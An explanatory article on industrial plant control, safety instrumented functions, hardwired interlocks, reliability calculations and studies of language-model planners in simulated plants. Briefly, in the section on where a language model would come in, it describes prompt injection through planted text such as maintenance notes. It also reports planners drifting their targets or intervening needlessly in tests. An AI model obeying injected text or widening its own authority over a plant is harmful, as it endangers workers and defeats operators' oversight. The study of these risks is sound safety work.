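# Hardwired interlocks and language-model controllers in industrial plants

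## How an industrial plant is controlled and protected

Process plants, such as refineries, chemical works and waterworks, turn raw materials into products by heating, mixing, reacting and separating them, often around the clock. Computers handle most of the minute-to-minute control. They read sensors, compare the readings with targets, and adjust valves and pumps to correct any difference. Other equipment acts only when a temperature or pressure is moving outside the range the vessels can withstand, and then it shuts the process down.

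Researchers have recently begun to try large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as planners for industrial plants. Some only advise the operators, while others send commands to the plant's controllers. Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on interlocks, which are older and much simpler. An interlock is a fixed rule, built in wiring or software, that blocks an action or forces a safe state when a stated condition holds. A hardwired interlock uses physical components such as relays and switches, so no software message can change its rule.

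### A tank that makes its own heat

A single vessel is enough to show how the pieces fit. Picture a stirred tank into which a pump continuously feeds a reactant. The reactant turns into product, the reaction gives off heat, and the product flows out at the bottom. An agitator keeps the contents mixed, and cold water running through a jacket around the tank carries the heat away. The temperature $T$ of the contents follows a simple balance:

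$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = Q_{\text{reaction}} - Q_{\text{removed}}$$

Here $C$ is the heat capacity of the contents, $Q_{\text{reaction}}$ is the heat that the reaction releases each second, and $Q_{\text{removed}}$ is the heat that the cooling water and the cold incoming feed absorb each second. The jacket removes heat roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the tank and the water, but the reaction rate rises much more steeply with temperature. An old rule of thumb is that it doubles for every 10 °C. Above some temperature, each further degree therefore adds more heat than the water can remove, and the tank heats up faster and faster for as long as reactant remains. This is a runaway reaction, which the *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines as an uncontrolled, accelerating reaction that rapidly raises temperature and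 pressure.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says in its guidance on control systems that heat-releasing reactions are particularly demanding because the loss of a single service, such as cooling or stirring, can create a hazard. The loss can be hard to detect. An agitator that has lost its blades still spins at the right speed, so HSE recommends measuring the torque on the shaft. For the same reason, it prefers measuring cooling-water flow to relying on a signal that the pump has stopped.

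### From the valve to the head office

Engineers sort the equipment around such a tank with the Purdue model, a widely used scheme from the 1990s that numbers devices by their distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies, lists possible uses of AI at each level, with language models mostly in the business levels at the top.

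Level 0 holds the field devices, which here are the temperature sensor in the tank, the feed valve, the cooling-water valve and the agitator's motor. A sensor only turns a temperature into an electrical signal, and an actuator only turns a signal into movement, both almost immediately.

Level 1 contains the programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read the sensors and drive valves, pumps and motors. A PLC runs the same short program repeatedly. On each pass, the tank's PLC compares the measured temperature with the setpoint (the target value, say 80 °C) and calculates how far to open the cooling valve. The usual formula combines the current error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. Cycle times for control loops range from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US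 standards institute. The output of the temperature loop can also become the setpoint of a faster loop that controls the flow of cooling water. This calculation does not check whether 80 °C is a sensible target. If the setpoint changes to 120 °C and nobody has programmed a limit, the PLC will reduce the flow of cooling water until the tank reaches that temperature.

People become involved at level 2, which contains the operator stations and the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, through which operators monitor and command many controllers at once. In a plant on a single site, a distributed control system often serves the same purpose. Operators answer alarms, change setpoints, and start or stop equipment at the pace of a person reading a screen. Data exchange with the field devices is not much faster. In one NIST example, the control centre collects readings from them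 every 5 or 60 seconds and sends new setpoints as required.

Software already changes setpoints in many plants. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes the usual arrangement at modern chemical plants. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the process to coordinate many control loops, and a real-time optimisation layer above it steers them toward economic goals. These systems handle limits reliably only while the model still fits the plant, which is one reason operators remain in the control room.

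Level 3 covers the whole site. Its systems store past readings, schedule maintenance and set which product the tank makes on each shift. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks, where staff handle orders, stock and production plans. *ISA-95*, a summary of a related standard by the OPC Foundation, an industry body, gives a time horizon of seconds to days for site operations and days to months for business planning. That standard puts sensors and actuators at level 1, PLCs at level 2 and SCADA at level 3, each one level higher than in the CISA guidance. The difference causes confusion, because a supplier who says a product "runs at level 2" may mean the controller or the operator's screen.

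The levels also serve as a plan for the network. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so an office computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to a PLC.

### Keeping the process on target, and stopping it

Nearly everything described so far serves production, and according to HSE, companies install process control primarily for economic reasons. Control keeps a process at its targets, and protection stops the process if control fails for any reason. Engineers try to keep the two separate so that one fault cannot disable both. A control loop runs continuously, and when it breaks, the temperature usually drifts within minutes. A protective device may not be needed for years, and it can be broken all that time without anyone noticing unless somebody tests it.

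The control side is called the basic process control system (BPCS). AIChE defines a BPCS as a system that takes signals from the process, operators and other programmable systems, and produces outputs that keep the process running as desired and within normal production limits. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, adds that a BPCS does not perform any safety instrumented function with a claimed safety integrity level (SIL) of 1 or above. SILs are four bands of required reliability, with SIL 4 the strictest. The tank's PLC, its cooling loop and the operators' screens all belong to the BPCS. A language model that sends setpoints would, in principle, also belong to it, because AIChE's definition allows for commands from another program.

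The safety instrumented system (SIS) protects the plant. It has its own sensors, logic solver (the device that evaluates the condition) and final elements, such as shut-off valves, all separate from those used for control. Each protective action against a particular hazard is called a safety instrumented function (SIF), and the tank has one. A second temperature sensor reports to the logic solver, which closes a dedicated valve in the feed line when the temperature reaches, say, 95 °C. Without fresh reactant, the reaction dies down, provided that little unreacted material has built up in the tank. Closing the feed also cuts off the cold stream that was helping to cool the contents, so the designer has to set the shut-off temperature well below the point at which the reaction runs out of control.

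According to NIST, an SIS used to have no connection to the rest of the control system. Some newer designs exchange data with the BPCS or combine control and safety in one product, but they must still meet IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems.

A trip takes the process to its safe state, and a demand is an occasion that requires a protection to act. "Interlock" is a looser term. HSE reserves it for rules that prevent an operator or a control system from taking a hazardous action, such as opening the feed while the agitator is stopped. Such an interlock releases by itself once the condition clears, whereas HSE says a trip should not reset itself without good justification. AIChE defines "interlock" broadly enough to cover both, and plant engineers commonly use it that way. It matters more whether the rule is implemented in software or in wiring. An interlock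 in the PLC's program runs on the same computer as the control loop, and anyone who can reprogram the PLC can alter it, but changing a relay circuit requires someone to rewire it at the cabinet.

The tank's last protection is a mechanical relief valve, which contains no electronics. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure in the tank overcomes the spring, and the valve then vents the contents into a separate catch tank. A power loss or false signal cannot stop it from opening. The designer must have sized the valve for the worst reaction the tank can produce, and everyone on the site would still rather avoid a release.

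### Where a language model would come in

Alhazmi points out that a trip forfeits production and takes the plant through shutdown and restart, the phases in which process-safety incidents concentrate. Operators therefore try to prevent trips. If an alarm sounds at 88 °C and the plant trips at 95 °C, the operator has to correct the problem before the temperature gets that high. *OperAItor* (2026), which proposes a language-model framework for chemical plants, describes this task as interpreting the alarms, identifying the likely cause, assessing the possible interventions and acting before the protective shutdown. Where a safety function depends on an operator, HSE typically assumes that the operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system.

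A language-model planner would take over part of this work. It is a large language model with tools such as a document search or a plant simulator. It proposes or sends supervisory actions, for example a new setpoint or a change of operating mode, while the PLC continues to run the control loops.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) provides a simulated reactor much like the tank above, with faults that a user can switch on. One fault is fouling, which gradually reduces heat transfer to the cooling water. The control loop compensates by opening the cooling valve wider, but once the valve is fully open, the loop cannot increase cooling any further. The temperature then rises unless someone lowers the feed setpoint. An engineer who expects fouling can program that response in advance, and Vyas and colleagues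 consider conventional methods indispensable for faults that designers anticipated. They argue for using a language model for faults that nobody anticipated, which have no programmed recovery.

The knowledge needed to handle such a fault is scattered across piping diagrams, cause-and-effect tables, control code, interlock lists and informal procedures. A language model can read much of this material in its existing form, but that may not be enough. *From Detection to Action* (2026), another study of language models for fault handling, warns that text search often misses the relationships between items, and that a plausible action can be unsafe if it is late or wrong.

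Alhazmi's language-model planner kept a simulated chemical plant within its limits in all 39 test runs. With basic control alone, 15 of those runs ended in a trip. A scripted table of rules, using the same interface and checks, prevented the trips just as well, but it identified the right cause in only 2 of those 15 runs, while the language model identified it in all 15. Any case for the language model here rests more on diagnosis than on preventing trips.

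But a language model has some properties that no other device in the plant has. CISA explains that developers usually build randomness into a language model's output, so the same input can produce different answers. A PLC with the same program, inputs and stored values gives the same output every time, so engineers can learn a lot from testing it. A planner that lowered the feed on Monday might respond to identical readings on Tuesday by calling for more cooling from a valve that is already wide open. Vyas and colleagues add that providers of cloud models may change them without notice, so the model in use may not be the one that was tested.

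Language models also make things up. Vyas and colleagues give examples such as invented component names, infeasible actions and disregard for an actuator's limits. An invented explanation is worse than an invented valve, which does little harm because no controller can open it. A planner that wrongly concludes that the temperature sensor is reading too high might raise the feed, and the command would be valid because it uses a real valve and a permitted value.

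A language model receives its instructions and its information in the same form, as text, so a sentence planted in a document can redirect it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Vyas and colleagues consider it a credible threat once a model reads plant text, which could include maintenance notes. An attacker can falsify the number that reaches a temperature loop, but the loop cannot take instructions from text.

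HSE guidance that predates language models already treated any learning system in direct control of a process as novel and asked for an adequate assessment of the risks. For the tank, such an assessment might start with a case in which a planner that can change the temperature and feed setpoints raises both and shows the operator plausible reasons for doing so. The assessors would then have to decide which commands the planner should be able to send, and what must remain true even if every command it sends is wrong.

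## How a protective interlock works

The tank's safety instrumented function (SIF) closes its own valve in the feed line at 95 °C, whatever the PLC, the operator or a planner is doing.

### From the sensor to the valve

The SIF's temperature sensor sits in a thermowell, a metal sleeve that sticks into the liquid and shields the sensor from it. A transmitter turns the reading into an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the transmitter's range is 0 to 200 °C, a reading of 95 °C produces 11.6 milliamps. The scale starts at 4 rather than 0 so that a broken wire, which carries no current, cannot be mistaken for a cold tank.

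The logic solver compares this current with the trip setting. Below 95 °C, it keeps power on the coil of a solenoid valve, a small electrically operated valve that lets compressed air into the actuator of the shut-off valve. The air holds the shut-off valve open against a spring. At 95 °C, the logic solver cuts the power, the solenoid valve releases the air, and the spring closes the shut-off valve. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the same chain for a high-pressure trip.

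Engineers call this arrangement de-energise-to-trip. *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, describes it as the typical design for safety systems. Its advantage is that a power cut, a severed cable or a loss of air closes the valve. But the spring may not move a valve stem that has corroded in place, and a transmitter stuck at 80 °C will never cause a trip.

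The design also depends on the safe state needing no energy. Stopping a feed needs none, but some protections need energy to act, such as those that inject a chemical to halt the reaction. HSE treats the power, air or water they need as part of the protection, with standby supplies where necessary. The tank still needs cooling after the trip, so a designer would probably pick a cooling-water valve that springs open when it loses its signal, unlike the feed valve, which springs shut. Lundteigen adds that for some chemical processes it is safest to keep running until the reaction is complete.

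Once the feed has stopped, the tank cools and the reading drops back below 95 °C. If the valve followed the reading, it would reopen, and the tank would heat up again with the original fault still there. Designers prevent this by latching the trip. In a relay circuit, a relay can feed its own coil through one of its contacts. When the temperature contact opens, the relay drops out and breaks that path too, so a falling temperature cannot re-energize it. Someone has to press a reset button, ideally after finding out what went wrong.

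If an interlock relies on a single sensor, a falsely low reading can remove the protection, and a falsely high one can shut down a healthy process. Many plants therefore install three sensors and trip when at least two exceed the limit, which is called two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting. If one sensor sticks at 80 °C, the other two can still trip the tank. If one wrongly reads 120 °C, it only triggers an alarm.

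Two sensors are cheaper but force a choice between fewer missed emergencies and fewer false trips. According to Kenexis' *Safety Instrumented Systems Engineering Handbook* (2017), a pair in which either sensor can trip the plant (1oo2) is the safest common arrangement, but it produces twice as many false trips as one sensor. Requiring both to agree (2oo2) cuts false trips by about a factor of ten but doubles the chance of missing a real emergency. Two shut-off valves piped in series work like a 1oo2 pair, because closing either one stops the flow.

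### How much time there is

A trip must act early enough to prevent the hazardous event. EEMUA's glossary entry *Process Safety Time* defines the term as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, assuming the safety function does nothing. According to Kenexis (2025), IEC 61511 requires designers to state how fast each SIF must respond to bring the process to a safe state within that time.

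Engineers measure process safety time from different starting points. Suppose the tank's cooling fails, the temperature takes ten minutes to climb from 80 °C to the trip point of 95 °C, and the pressure becomes dangerous four minutes later. By EEMUA's definition, the process safety time starts at the failure and is 14 minutes. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, counts from the trip point because the moment of the original failure may be impossible to determine. By that method, the process safety time is four minutes.

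The difference matters because, under a common rule of thumb, a SIF should respond in less than half the process safety time. Half of 14 minutes gives a limit of seven, which would be far too slow for a function that cannot start until four minutes before the hazard. Dearden's definition gives a limit of two minutes. The trade journal PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) avoids confusion by using separate names for the time before the trip point and the time after it. The IEC 61511 committee evidently sees some need for clarification too, since Kenexis reports that the subject took up much of a meeting in late 2024.

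Those two minutes have to cover the time it takes for heat to soak through the thermowell, for the valve to move, and for the leftover reactant to burn off. Some of these delays grow as the equipment ages. Dearden calculates that the half-time rule leaves room for a SIF to slow down by about 7% a year for ten years. That is far more than the 0.5% a year Dearden suggests allowing for an electrical contact, but it may be realistic for a valve that handles a sticky liquid.

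### Relays, safety PLCs, relief valves and light curtains

The oldest way to build the logic is with relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. For the tank, a small electronic unit called a trip amplifier opens a contact when the transmitter's current passes a fixed setting. The wiring between the contacts determines the logic. The circuit has no program, so changing it means rewiring it or turning an adjustment by hand.

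That protection covers only the hardwired parts, though. Many modern transmitters contain a processor, and technicians can adjust their range remotely. If someone changed the range from 0–200 °C to 0–400 °C, each temperature would produce the current that used to represent half that temperature. The relays would then trip at 190 °C instead of 95 °C, even though nobody had changed them. HSE lists accidental re-ranging among the faults to guard against, and one remedy it gives is to use these instruments with a plain analogue output and no remote setting. It also wants a trip signal to act directly on the contactor that cuts a motor's power, without passing through digital motor controls.

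Larger plants mostly use a safety PLC, a programmable controller that its manufacturer has designed and certified for safety functions. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains that an ordinary single controller can fail with its outputs frozen or energised. Either fault would hold the tank's feed valve open, so a safety PLC tests itself constantly. It may switch an output off for a few milliseconds, too briefly for the valve to move, and check whether the output changed. Lundteigen estimates that such checks find 80–99% of a safety controller's dangerous faults, whereas shutdown valves often have no automatic checks.

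According to Kenexis, the choice between hardwired and programmable logic is mainly about cost, since hardwired logic is cheap for a few functions and programmable logic saves money and engineering effort for many. But software can change almost everything in a safety PLC, including the trip setting, the voting and the logic. HSE counts parameter settings as software and warns that remote diagnostic links can create danger by altering them.

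"Hardwired" is a stronger claim than "deterministic" because a relay circuit with a simple sensor has no setting that a message could change. A safety PLC is deterministic, like any other PLC, which makes it easier to test than a language model, but people can still change its program. If an engineer, an intruder or a planner with too much access raises the trip setting to 195 °C, the PLC will apply the new limit as consistently as the old one.

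A hardwired interlock is not necessarily more reliable, however. A relay's contacts can weld shut, and a basic relay circuit has no self-test to reveal it. HSE prefers transmitters to simple on-off switches as sensors, because switches give no reading to compare with other instruments. A person at the cabinet can also defeat a relay circuit with a piece of wire, but hardwiring removes the possibility of defeating it over the network. For emergency shutdown, Norway's offshore rules similarly require that control-room staff be able to bring the installation to a safe condition by hand, independently of anything programmable.

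A relief valve opens without any electronics, so software cannot raise its opening pressure, and Lundteigen does not count it as a SIF. But if software changes the recipe in a way that makes the reaction more violent, the reaction could generate vapour faster than the valve can release it.

In factories, interlocks more often protect people from moving machinery. A light curtain is a row of infrared beams across the opening of a press or a robot cell. When a hand breaks a beam, the curtain's output switches off and the machine stops. The equivalent of process safety time is the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger, which must be long enough for the machine to stop before the hand reaches it. If a hand moves at 2 metres a second and the press takes 0.2 seconds to stop, the curtain has to be at least 40 centimetres away.

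Fixed guards such as fences contain no software, but many light curtains have settings that make them ignore certain beams or switch off briefly while a pallet passes through. Anyone who can change those settings can open a gap in the guard. Lundteigen also points out that machines often have no separate control system, so safety functions run as part of normal operation. A packaging line may therefore lack the separation that the tank's design relies on, and a planner with access to that line's controller would need different restrictions.

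### How likely it is to fail

The faults that matter most in a trip that rarely has to act are what engineers call dangerous undetected failures: they stop the function from working and raise no alarm. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, derives the usual estimate of their effect. If such failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance that a single device has failed by time $t$ after its last test is

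$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t$$

as long as $\lambda t$ is small. The average over a test interval $T$ is the average probability of failure on demand:

$$\mathrm{PFD_{avg}} \approx \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 a year, or one hidden failure per century on average, and technicians test the function every year. A failure will go unnoticed for half a year on average, so the function is out of action for half a year in every hundred. This gives a PFD of 0.005. The function would fail to act on one demand in 200, so it reduces the frequency of the accident by a factor of 200.

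IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, sorts these figures into the four safety integrity levels:

| Level | PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

With a PFD of 0.005, the tank's trip falls within SIL 2. If the company tested it only every two years, the PFD would double to 0.01, the edge of SIL 1. To earn the rating, the trip must also meet the standards' requirements for redundancy and for how engineers develop and check the system. The PFD bands apply to functions that are needed no more than about once a year. For a light curtain that workers interrupt all day, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

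According to Keswick's *Safety Instrumented System Functional Safety Assessment Experiences* (2019), most SIFs in the process industry need SIL 1 or SIL 2. Keswick regards a SIL 4 requirement as a sign that the risk analysis or the process itself is flawed. Lundteigen doubts that anyone could collect enough evidence to support a PFD below 0.00001 for a function that acts so rarely.

The PFD of a SIF is roughly the sum of the PFDs of its sensor, logic solver and valve. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) lists failure rates for a pressure trip. With one of each device and yearly tests, those rates give a PFD of about 0.0022 for the transmitter, 0.0001 for the logic solver and 0.0092 for the valve assembly. The total is 0.0115, which is SIL 1. The valve accounts for 80% of that total, and more sophisticated logic would hardly reduce it. These figures may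 understate the logic solver's share, because its failure rates come from certificates while the others come from a reliability handbook, but HSE also describes actuators as frequently the least reliable part of a trip.

Redundancy lowers the PFD, but by less than a formula that assumes independent failures would predict. For three sensors in a 2oo3 vote, that formula is $(\lambda T)^2$, so with the earlier values the PFD drops from 0.005 to 0.0001. But if a technician calibrates all three sensors wrongly, or the same deposit coats them all, they fail together. If 10% of dangerous failures are of this kind, they add 0.0005, which brings the total to 0.0006, six times the estimate for independent failures.

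Easton's *Safety Integrity Verification and Validation of a High Integrity Pressure Protection System* describes a case where both effects matter. A high-integrity pressure protection system (HIPPS) is a stand-alone safety system for equipment that is too weak for the highest pressure it might be exposed to. It shuts off the source of pressure, whereas a relief valve lets the contents out. In this case, a new compression plant delivered sour gas at about 550 bar to wells rated for 385 to 450 bar. The gas was toxic, so a release could have endangered anyone nearby.

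The design had three pressure transmitters in a 2oo3 vote, triplicated logic, two solenoid valves and a single gate valve. Even with a full test every three months, its PFD was 0.0093, only just inside SIL 2. The gate valve contributed most to this figure, and adding a second one in series would have lowered it by a third, to 0.0062.

All of these results depend on proof tests, which are periodic checks for hidden failures. Lundteigen describes one for a pressure transmitter. Technicians isolate it from the process and apply pressure up to the trip setting, while control-room staff check that the logic solver registers the right value. During the test, they block the trip's output so that production can continue, which means the function cannot protect the plant.

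HSE wants tests to cover the whole chain and, where this is safe, to reproduce the conditions expected at a real trip. A valve that closes easily in an empty pipe may stick against full flow. Companies often test the parts separately, because closing the main valve stops production. Some companies move the valve only partway during normal operation. HSE accepts this as a useful check but not as a proof test, because it cannot show that the valve shuts tightly.

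The simple formula assumes that every test finds every fault. If the yearly test of the tank's trip instead misses 10% of dangerous faults, and these remain hidden for the system's 20-year life, the missed faults contribute an average of 0.01 to the PFD and the other 90% contribute 0.0045. The total is 0.0145, so the trip reduces risk by a factor of about 70 instead of 200. The formula also doesn't include mistakes such as a wrong trip setting. Easton leaves these out because there is little verifiable data on them, and relies on competent staff and careful procedures instead.

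### What an interlock leaves uncovered

Even a perfectly reliable interlock covers only the hazards its designers identified. Engineers begin with a structured review of what could go wrong, then specify a SIF for each hazard that needs one. If nobody considered a delivery of the wrong reactant, and that reactant produces gas at 70 °C, the temperature trip will not respond. Some accidents also begin without any disturbance in the process. Lundteigen's examples are a leak from an undiscovered crack and a load falling from a crane. A temperature sensor in the tank would not detect the leak, though gas detectors might.

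Interlocks also act when they should not. Easton expected the pressure protection system to close its valve needlessly about once every eleven years. At that rate, a site with fifty similar functions would have four or five false trips a year, each followed by a restart. Fail-safe design contributes to false trips because a blown fuse or a loose wire causes a shutdown. Lundteigen notes that an unnecessary activation can be dangerous, as when an airbag goes off in a moving car.

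The trip also cannot prevent problems that develop below its limit. A planner might hold the tank at 92 °C for months because the reaction runs faster there. The higher temperature could gradually damage the lining, or produce enough of an unwanted by-product to spoil the batch. The trip would not act because the temperature never reaches 95 °C, and only an inspection of the vessel or a laboratory test of the product would reveal the problem.

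## Where a language model can sit in the control hierarchy

The damage a wrong output can do at the tank depends largely on who or what acts on it. The same model, with the same chance of error, might write a weekly report for the planners or move the cooling valve. The table lists six arrangements, roughly from least to most authority.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | Time available | Who or what acts on it |
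|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business analysis | Exported plant records, orders, maintenance history | Reports and schedules | Hours to days | Planners and engineers |
| Advice to operators | Alarms, trends, procedures | An explanation, with suggested checks or actions | Minutes | An operator, by hand |
| Proposals for approval | The same, plus a list of permitted actions | A specific setpoint or mode | Minutes, including the approval | The PLC, once an operator agrees |
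| Setpoints within limits | The same, plus the limits | A setpoint that takes effect by itself | Minutes | The PLC |
| Drafting PLC code | An engineer's request, signal lists, existing programs | A control program | Hours to weeks | The PLC, once an engineer has loaded the program |
| Direct control | Sensor readings | A valve or heater position | Milliseconds to minutes | The valve or heater |

Code drafting is hard to place in the control hierarchy because the model needs no live connection to the plant, but the code it writes may run continuously on the PLC for years.

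### Reports and advice

At the business level, the model works on exported records, far from any controller. Suppose it studies a year of temperatures and valve positions and wrongly concludes that the cooling jacket can go another six months without cleaning. If the planners accept this, fouling continues and the tank has less cooling in reserve when something else fails, but engineers have weeks to notice the mistake.

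Advice to operators has to arrive much faster. In the earlier example, a cooling failure takes the tank from 80 to 95 °C in ten minutes. Even at a steady rate, the temperature would rise from the alarm at 88 °C to the trip at 95 °C in less than five minutes, and a real runaway accelerates. In that time, the model must produce an answer, the operator must read it and act, and the tank must respond.

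If the model wrongly reports that a temperature sensor is faulty, the operator may leave the feed running and lose the minutes available to correct the problem. The trip then closes the feed valve, causing a shutdown. The same mistake about the trip's own sensor would be worse, because it might persuade someone to bypass the trip.

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee good advice either. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for testing the actions that language models recommend in industrial plants. In one example, a model correctly recognises a loss of cooling in a heat-producing reactor, but recommends a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late. The framework therefore assesses the action separately from the diagnosis. A model that cannot find the cause may still be right to recommend waiting, checking an instrument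 or calling someone more senior.

### Proposals that need approval

Misra and colleagues distinguish three levels of authority. At A0 (advisory), the model can explain, set priorities and suggest checks, but it cannot issue an executable instruction. At A1 (supervised), it can propose corrective actions within set bounds for a person to approve, if the conditions in the plant's procedures hold. At A2 (constrained autonomous), it can propose actions from a predefined set and within a fixed operating range. Separate checks enforce these limits.

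These levels can tighten during an event, for instance when a sensor becomes unreliable, but the model cannot loosen them by arguing that the situation requires more authority. In one of the framework's test cases, set in a distillation column, the model has too little authority to act directly, so the correct response is to refer the decision to someone else.

In the step from A0 to A1, a new setpoint and a button to accept it replace the paragraph of advice the operator saw before. This saves time and avoids typing errors, but it makes accepting a proposal easier than checking it. Some proposals are hard to judge at a glance because, as *OperAItor* points out, recovery from a fault may require coordinated adjustments across several connected units.

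A model might propose cooling the tank by raising the feed rate, because the incoming liquid is cold. The temperature would dip at first, which would seem to confirm the idea. Then the extra reactant would react and release more heat than before. The trip would stop the feed at 95 °C, but by then the tank would hold more unreacted material than the designers may have allowed for.

### Software that already writes setpoints

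Model predictive control, the main form of advanced process control, was changing setpoints without human approval long before language models existed. At each step, it predicts how the process will develop and chooses the moves that minimise a cost such as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(y_k-r)^2+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{N}(\Delta u_k)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_{\min}\le y_k\le y_{\max}$$

Here $y_k$ is the predicted temperature $k$ steps ahead, $r$ is the target, and $\Delta u_k$ is the controller's change to the setpoint or valve position. The weight $\lambda$ discourages abrupt moves. Similar limits apply to the adjustments. The controller carries out the first move, takes new measurements and repeats the calculation.

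This precedent helps the case for language models in that plants already have a place for such software, and the controllers below it can enforce limits whatever the source of a command. For example, the tank's PLC could reject any temperature setpoint outside 75–85 °C. But settings that are each within limits can still be dangerous in combination. A high feed and an 85 °C setpoint, both permitted, could overwhelm a jacket that has lost half its heat transfer. Model predictive control can also choose this combination if its model still assumes a clean jacket.

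Engineers can inspect the equation, and its target $r$ stays where they set it, whereas a language model may reinterpret the target. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested this on a simulated column that separates a liquid into two products. Model predictive control held both products at their target purity. In some runs, a language model above it could change the two targets every five minutes.

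When the column had to reach a new operating point far from its usual one, adding the language model reduced the accumulated error to at most 36% of the error under model predictive control alone. Adjusting the targets helped there because the controller's simplified equations fitted the column poorly. But when the feed changed and the targets needed to stay the same, adding the language model made the accumulated error about ten times larger.

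In the worst runs, the language model treated the drifting purity as a new specification. It lowered the target to match the product, the product got worse, and it lowered the target again, until the column stopped separating properly. In Rosenthal's follow-up tests, adding one clarifying instruction to the prompt eliminated this behaviour, including in a case where it had occurred in six of ten runs. The fix was easy to make, but only after someone had worked out which instruction was missing.

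Rosenthal recommends model predictive control for steady operation and a language model only where the plant needs new targets. A second language model also handled disturbances poorly. Its results did not confirm the first model's advantage in reaching new targets, because too many of its runs failed to finish.

### A language model running a simulated plant

Alhazmi went further and let a language model handle emergencies in a simulated plant without human approval. The plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem that Eastman's engineers derived from a real chemical process. It has a reactor, a separator, a stripper that purifies the product and a recycle stream that connects them. Interlocks shut the plant down if the reactor's pressure exceeds 3,000 kPa, its temperature exceeds 175 °C, or the liquid level in a vessel gets too high or too low.

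The 39 runs covered 13 scenarios, each with three patterns of measurement noise. In five scenarios, the basic controls could cope and the right response was to do nothing. In another five, runs under the basic controls always ended in a trip. The other three changed the product's composition target by more than the basic controls could follow.

A new alarm called the language model into action, as did a routine check every two hours. Software first prepared a summary with the distance to each limit, the time left before the plant would reach it and the recent trends. The model could try out an action in a simulator before deciding. It then had to choose one diagnosis from a list of twelve and one of five kinds of action:

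- change a setpoint within limits
- switch on a ready-made control function
- run an approved procedure
- order an orderly shutdown
- do nothing

The language model could not move a valve, because the interface offered no such action. Separate software checked the size and frequency of each change, and simulated six hours of operation to see whether a setpoint change or a new control function would cause a trip. If the software rejected a proposal, the model got one chance to revise it. Accepted changes took effect after three minutes, and the model could act at most once every 15 minutes and 12 times per run.

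The main configuration, Claude Sonnet 5 with a high reasoning setting, avoided every trip. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did too, at about 7 cents per run compared with $2.32 for Sonnet. Sonnet with a low reasoning setting had one trip in 39 runs, and GLM-5.2 had two. The plant's conventional advanced controls also avoided every trip and lost less production. In the scenarios where basic control failed, Sonnet kept the reactant feed about 19% lower than the conventional controls did.

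The three trips had different causes. Sonnet, at its low setting, misdiagnosed a feed-composition problem as a sticking valve. GLM-5.2 caused the other two trips. In one, it reached the correct diagnosis and then abandoned it. In the other, it intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and its changes drained the stripper until the low-level interlock tripped.

The models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that called for no action, and only one of those 42 runs ended in a trip. Needless interventions may do more harm in a real plant, particularly if operators have to keep track of changes they didn't make.

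Alhazmi also repeated Sonnet's runs without the simulation check, and then without any checks. Sonnet still avoided every trip, which suggests that the checks had not been blocking many dangerous proposals. It also means that Sonnet's runs hardly tested the checks. In two of the three failures, the problem built up over a series of changes that each passed the checks individually.

Whether the model could detect a problem depended on what the summary included. In one scenario, it left the product's composition 13.6 percentage points from its target in all three runs. After Alhazmi added the difference between target and measurement to the summary, the model corrected it every time. On the tank, a model would likewise fail to detect missing agitator blades if the summary omitted the agitator's torque.

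The time scale is probably the biggest obstacle to applying these results to the tank. In one scenario, the first alarm came about three hours before the basic controls would have tripped the plant. For the tank, that interval is less than five minutes. A three-minute delay would use up most of it, and the 15-minute limit would rule out a second attempt before the trip. The three minutes were also an assumption, since the simulation ignored the response time of the provider's servers.

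### Drafting the PLC's program

A model that drafts code has plenty of time, and engineers can test its work before the plant depends on it. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant with four levels of access. It can discuss the program, write code on request, send it to a compiler when the engineer starts that step, and load it onto the PLC once the engineer confirms.

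The researchers demonstrated the assistant on a machine that sorts metal discs by colour. The assistant had the list of inputs and outputs, the signal names and parts of the existing program, but the researchers still had to explain where the discs were stored, how the sensors showed that a magazine was full and which way the conveyor moved. They have not yet measured how often the assistant gets a program right.

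Kersting and Benndorf collect published figures for other tools. Feedback from a compiler, a grammar checker and formal verification raised one tool's success rate from 47% to 72%. Another, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced verifiable programs for 68% of easy tasks and 42% of medium ones. Current models would probably do better. A more recent tool, Spec2Control, turned written descriptions into control diagrams with 98.6% of the connections correct across 65 test cases, and cut the engineering work by at least 94%.

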